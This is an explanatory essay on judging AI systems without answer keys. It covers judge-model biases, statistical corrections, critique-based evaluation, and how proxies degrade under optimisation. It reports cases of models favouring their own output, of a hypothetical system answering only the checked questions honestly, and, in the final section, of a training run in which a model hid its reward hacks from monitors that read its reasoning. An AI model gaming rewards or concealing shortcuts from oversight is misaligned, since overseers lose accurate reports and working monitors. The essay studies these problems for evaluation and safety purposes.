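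Judge models also have systematic biases. Huyen describes judges that favor the first answer they read, the longer answer or their own. Her figures come from 2023 models, but judges still favor their own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

The research group Epoch AI found the same bias on real work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a set of tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six recent models. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. If the foundation asked such a model to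 choose between its own research plan and a person's, the foundation might well end up with the worse plan.

### Correcting a judge with verified answers

If the foundation knows the true answers to some questions, it can measure the judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose the foundation wants to know how often its system is right. The judge reads the system's answers to 5,000 questions and approves 80% of them. Experts have verified the true answers to another 100 questions. The judge approves 84 of the system's answers to these questions, but only 75 are right, so its approval rate is nine percentage points too high.

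estimated accuracy = judge's approval rate on unverified questions + (true accuracy − judge's approval rate) on verified questions
= 0.80 + (0.75 − 0.84) = 0.71

Statisticians call this *prediction-powered inference*. It gives the right result on average, however biased the judge is, as long as the verified questions are a random sample of the questions that matter.

The correction is noisy, because it depends on only 100 questions. A judge whose verdicts have little to do with the truth can even make the estimate worse than the plain 75% from the verified answers. The remedy is to take a weighted average of the two estimates, giving more weight to the corrected one when the judge's verdicts track the truth closely. With the best weights and an unlimited supply of verdicts, the number of verified answers needed for a given precision falls to

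1 − ρ²

of the usual number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. A correlation of 0.5 therefore saves a quarter of the verified answers.

### Why a weaker judge saves at most half

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that ρ² cannot exceed one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. No correction can then cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and assumes that the judge is right at least half the time.

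Part of the proof shows that no other unbiased method can beat the weighted average, unless it also uses the content of the questions. The rest shows that a weaker judge leaves at least half of the variance unexplained. It can be sketched as follows, with *b* as the accuracy of the system under test:

1. Before the judge says anything, the variance of a right-or-wrong score is *b*(1 − *b*).
2. After a verdict, the answer has some probability *r* of being right, and the remaining variance is *r*(1 − *r*).
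3. Someone who guessed "right" with probability *r* would be wrong with probability 2*r*(1 − *r*), which is twice the remaining variance.
4. Guessing "right" every time gives an error rate of 1 − *b*. Following a judge that is no more accurate than the system cannot beat that, and neither can the random guesses in step 3.
5. The remaining variance is therefore at least (1 − *b*)/2 on average. That is at least half of *b*(1 − *b*), because *b* is at most 1.

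Suppose the system is right 90% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong ones but also 90 of the 900 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Combining this judge's verdicts with 100 verified answers estimates the system's accuracy at most as precisely as 164 verified answers would without the judge.

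If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge that approves everything will agree with the truth 90% of the time, yet it will save nothing. High agreement with experts, the usual argument for a judge model, is therefore weak evidence that the judge is useful.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues, AI judges mostly saved fewer verified answers than the limit allows. The judges were leading models of 2024, used on a general-knowledge exam and on comparisons of chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong verdicts, a judge saved more than half of the verified answers only when it graded a much weaker model, Llama 2 7B. The limit is looser for better judges. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system it grades, one verified answer used with the judge can be worth up to four used without it. This could happen when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

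The prospects are worse for evaluating a system that is stronger than every available judge, especially if nobody corrects the verdicts. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own, and its own answers are wrong on 20 of them. A model that gets the other 80 right and 10 of those 20 right agrees with the judge 90 times. A perfect model agrees only 80 times, so the judge ranks it lower. Dorner and colleagues proved that the ranking always reverses if every model correctly answers all the yes-or-no questions that the judge answers correctly.

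Random errors do much less damage than errors that affect some models more than others. In another of their experiments, a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, still ranked ten models almost perfectly.

For its own question the foundation has no verified answers, so a method that at best doubles their value doesn't help.

### Judges without any verified answers

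In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied what anyone could learn from an unlimited number of verdicts without knowing any true answers.

Suppose a judge approves 70% of one system's answers and 60% of another's. If the judge is perfect, those rates are the systems' accuracies. But if it approves 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, the accuracies are 75% and 50%. Both explanations fit the data exactly, and more verdicts from the same judge would not help choose between them. A second judge would add more approval rates, but also more unknown error rates.

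The ranking is safer because the first system comes out ahead in both cases. Vossler and colleagues proved that a judge's right-or-wrong verdicts identify the ranking if the judge has the same error rates for every system and is more likely to approve right answers than wrong ones. If judges favor their own answers but treat all other systems alike, two judges and four systems are enough to identify the ranking.

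With three or more grades, even the ranking can be impossible to identify. Suppose a judge grades 100 research plans from each of two systems as weak (1 point), fair (2) or strong (3). The judge may be accurate, or it may be harsh and mark half of the strong plans as fair and half of the fair plans as weak:

| | Weak | Fair | Strong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A, judge's grades | 40 | 30 | 30 | 1.90 |
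| System B, judge's grades | 35 | 50 | 15 | 1.80 |
| System A, true grades if the judge is harsh | 40 | 0 | 60 | 2.20 |
| System B, true grades if the judge is harsh | 0 | 70 | 30 | 2.30 |

System A is better if the judge is accurate, and System B is better if the judge is harsh. The ranking can depend on harshness in this way even when the judge treats both systems alike and never grades a plan too high. Vossler and colleagues proved that adding judges does not, in general, remove the problem. A foundation that wants a ranking it can defend should therefore ask judges whether each plan meets a stated standard, instead of asking for marks out of ten.

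Their theorem uses only how often each judge gives each grade. Liu and Chen compare judges item by item, which gives more information and lets them estimate error rates without knowing the true answers. But this method requires assumptions about how the judges' errors are related, such as independence, and language models share many errors.

Vossler and colleagues recommend expressing assumptions about the judges as probabilities and checking how much the ranking changes when those assumptions change. This gave more accurate rankings on several benchmarks and more realistic margins of error. The margins are wider because they include uncertainty about the judges, which a larger sample cannot reduce, as well as sampling error.

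### Answers that survive their critics

Checking one alleged error is often much easier than judging a whole answer. Many people who couldn't certify a 50-page proof could check whether a counterexample refutes the lemma on page 12. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this difference to evaluate answers without an answer key. Under their standard, *critique-resilient correctness*, an answer is accepted if no critic produces a specific error that a person or model with limited time can confirm. An answer also fails if it leaves out so many steps that nobody can check it, so a system can't escape criticism by being vague.

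Their test works as follows:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. The question stays in the test only if no other model finds a confirmed fault in the question or the answer.
2. Another model answers the question.
3. The model that wrote the question either accepts this answer or points to a specific error and gives evidence for it.
4. Models that took no part in the exchange vote on the alleged error. If they are not unanimous, a person decides whether the claim is valid.

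Marro and colleagues ran this on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, with 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics. The scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with results from three mathematics competitions. These correlations are encouraging, although models released years apart should be easy to rank.

The method needs critics that can find errors in answers they could not have produced. Marro and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.4, as a stand-in for the truth. By this measure, the models answered between 16% and 99% of questions correctly, but their critiques were sound 88% to 96% of the time. Some wrong answers still survived the critiques. Among 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, GPT-5.4 found 160 pairs whose answers contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each should be wrong. Most of these pairs involved weak models.

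The standard depends on how well the critics find errors. A confirmed error shows that an answer is wrong, but an answer that survives criticism may still contain an error that nobody found. Better critics can recheck old answers later, so a verdict of "correct" is always provisional.

The method also needs errors that someone can check locally. These are common in mathematics and programming, where a critic can point to a failed test, an algebra mistake or two contradictory lines. Marro and colleagues say that subjective evaluations lack such errors, as do some claims that something exists but that give no way to construct it. They leave open whether the method can work for ethical reasoning or policy analysis.

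A research plan falls in between. A critic can show that the budget doesn't add up, that the sample is too small to detect the expected effect, or that a cited result doesn't exist. But no single line of the plan shows that the programme won't be worthwhile or that the money would do more good elsewhere. The foundation could use critics to reject plans with definite faults, but it would still have to choose among the rest.

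### From questions with answers to questions without

Researchers defend most proxies by showing that they track accuracy on questions with known answers. For example, more consistent forecasters had better Brier scores. Researchers then infer that the proxies will also track accuracy on questions without known answers, but this inference needs its own evidence.

In the earlier example, the judge approved 80% of the system's answers, and its approval rate on the verified questions was nine points too high, so the estimate was 71%. Suppose the 100 verified questions were exam questions, while the 5,000 others required open-ended assessments, on which the judge's approval rate is 25 points too high. The true figure is then 55%. Verifying another 10,000 exam questions would make the 71% estimate more precise but bring it no closer to 55%.

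Such differences seem likely because questions that resolve tend to be short-term and clearly defined. Even among these questions, a measure's link with accuracy can vary widely, as it did for peer prediction across exam subjects.

A correlation may also come from something, such as general ability, that doesn't carry over to questions without feedback. Training rewards right answers on questions that developers can check, but on other questions a more able model may only be better at giving consistent answers.

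A dishonest system creates a harder problem, because if it can tell which questions somebody will check, it can answer those honestly and say whatever suits it on the rest. The evidence from resolved questions would then all be favorable but wouldn't apply to the foundation's question.

The foundation can test part of the argument on several hundred old programmes whose results are largely in. Someone would seal the results, and the foundation would tune its proxy on programmes that succeeded or failed within two years, apply it to programmes that took twenty, and then unseal the results. Splitting the programmes at random would be a much weaker test, because both halves would contain the same kinds of question. The system's training data must also not include the outcomes, which rules out famous programmes.

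Nobody can yet observe people judging systems far beyond their understanding, so Marro and colleagues replaced the human adjudicators with weak models, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to judge disputes between much stronger ones. The rankings hardly changed, with rank correlations of at least 0.98. This supports using local checks when the judge is much weaker than the models it judges, but only in mathematics and with critics that nobody had trained to mislead the judge. Marro and colleagues warn that models might learn to make errors that such checks miss.

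Using questions that have not yet resolved avoids testing the system on outcomes it has already seen. The foundation could record its proxy scores today for questions that will resolve in one, three and ten years, and later check how well the scores tracked accuracy over each period. If the correlation fell from 0.6 at one year to 0.4 at three and 0.2 at ten, there would be little reason to trust the proxy on a question that never resolves. The foundation would need a fairly large sample to detect such a decline, because a correlation measured on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 0.2.

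A correlation that held steady would be encouraging but not conclusive, because "worthwhile" also depends on values, on what else the money could have done, and on the distant future. The foundation would have to test those differences separately, for example by asking about policy effects that researchers later measured in a randomized trial. Some of the gap will always remain, because the test cannot include questions that never resolve.

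### When a proxy becomes a training target

Even a proxy that passes such a test can fail once people optimize for it. Suppose a judge's mark for a research plan is the plan's quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A plan marked three points above average is then expected to be only 1.5 points better than average, with error accounting for the other 1.5. Choosing the highest-marked plan from a larger pool selects for larger errors as well as better plans.

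Training can do more damage than selection because it changes the answers. If flattering the judge is easier than improving the plan, training will reinforce flattery. The earlier correlation between marks and quality came from plans whose authors were not trying to please this judge, so it is weak evidence about the new plans.

A *reward hack* is a shortcut that earns a model a high score without doing the task as intended. Google's developers can look for reward hacks by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where it often mentions the shortcut. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks accidentally applied to this reasoning too. The model could therefore avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning them.

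Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who used those terms to measure cheating would have concluded that it had fallen by more than half.

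If hacks rose in line with those features, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the penalty led the model to mention hacks less often. It was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

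Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The foundation could likewise keep some of its other tests out of training, though they would still become less useful if it repeatedly chose the version of the system that scored best on them.

Training also makes old corrections out of date, because a judge's bias depends on the model it is grading. A judge that scored a model nine points too high before training may score it twenty points too high afterward. The foundation would need newly verified answers after each round of training to measure the current bias.
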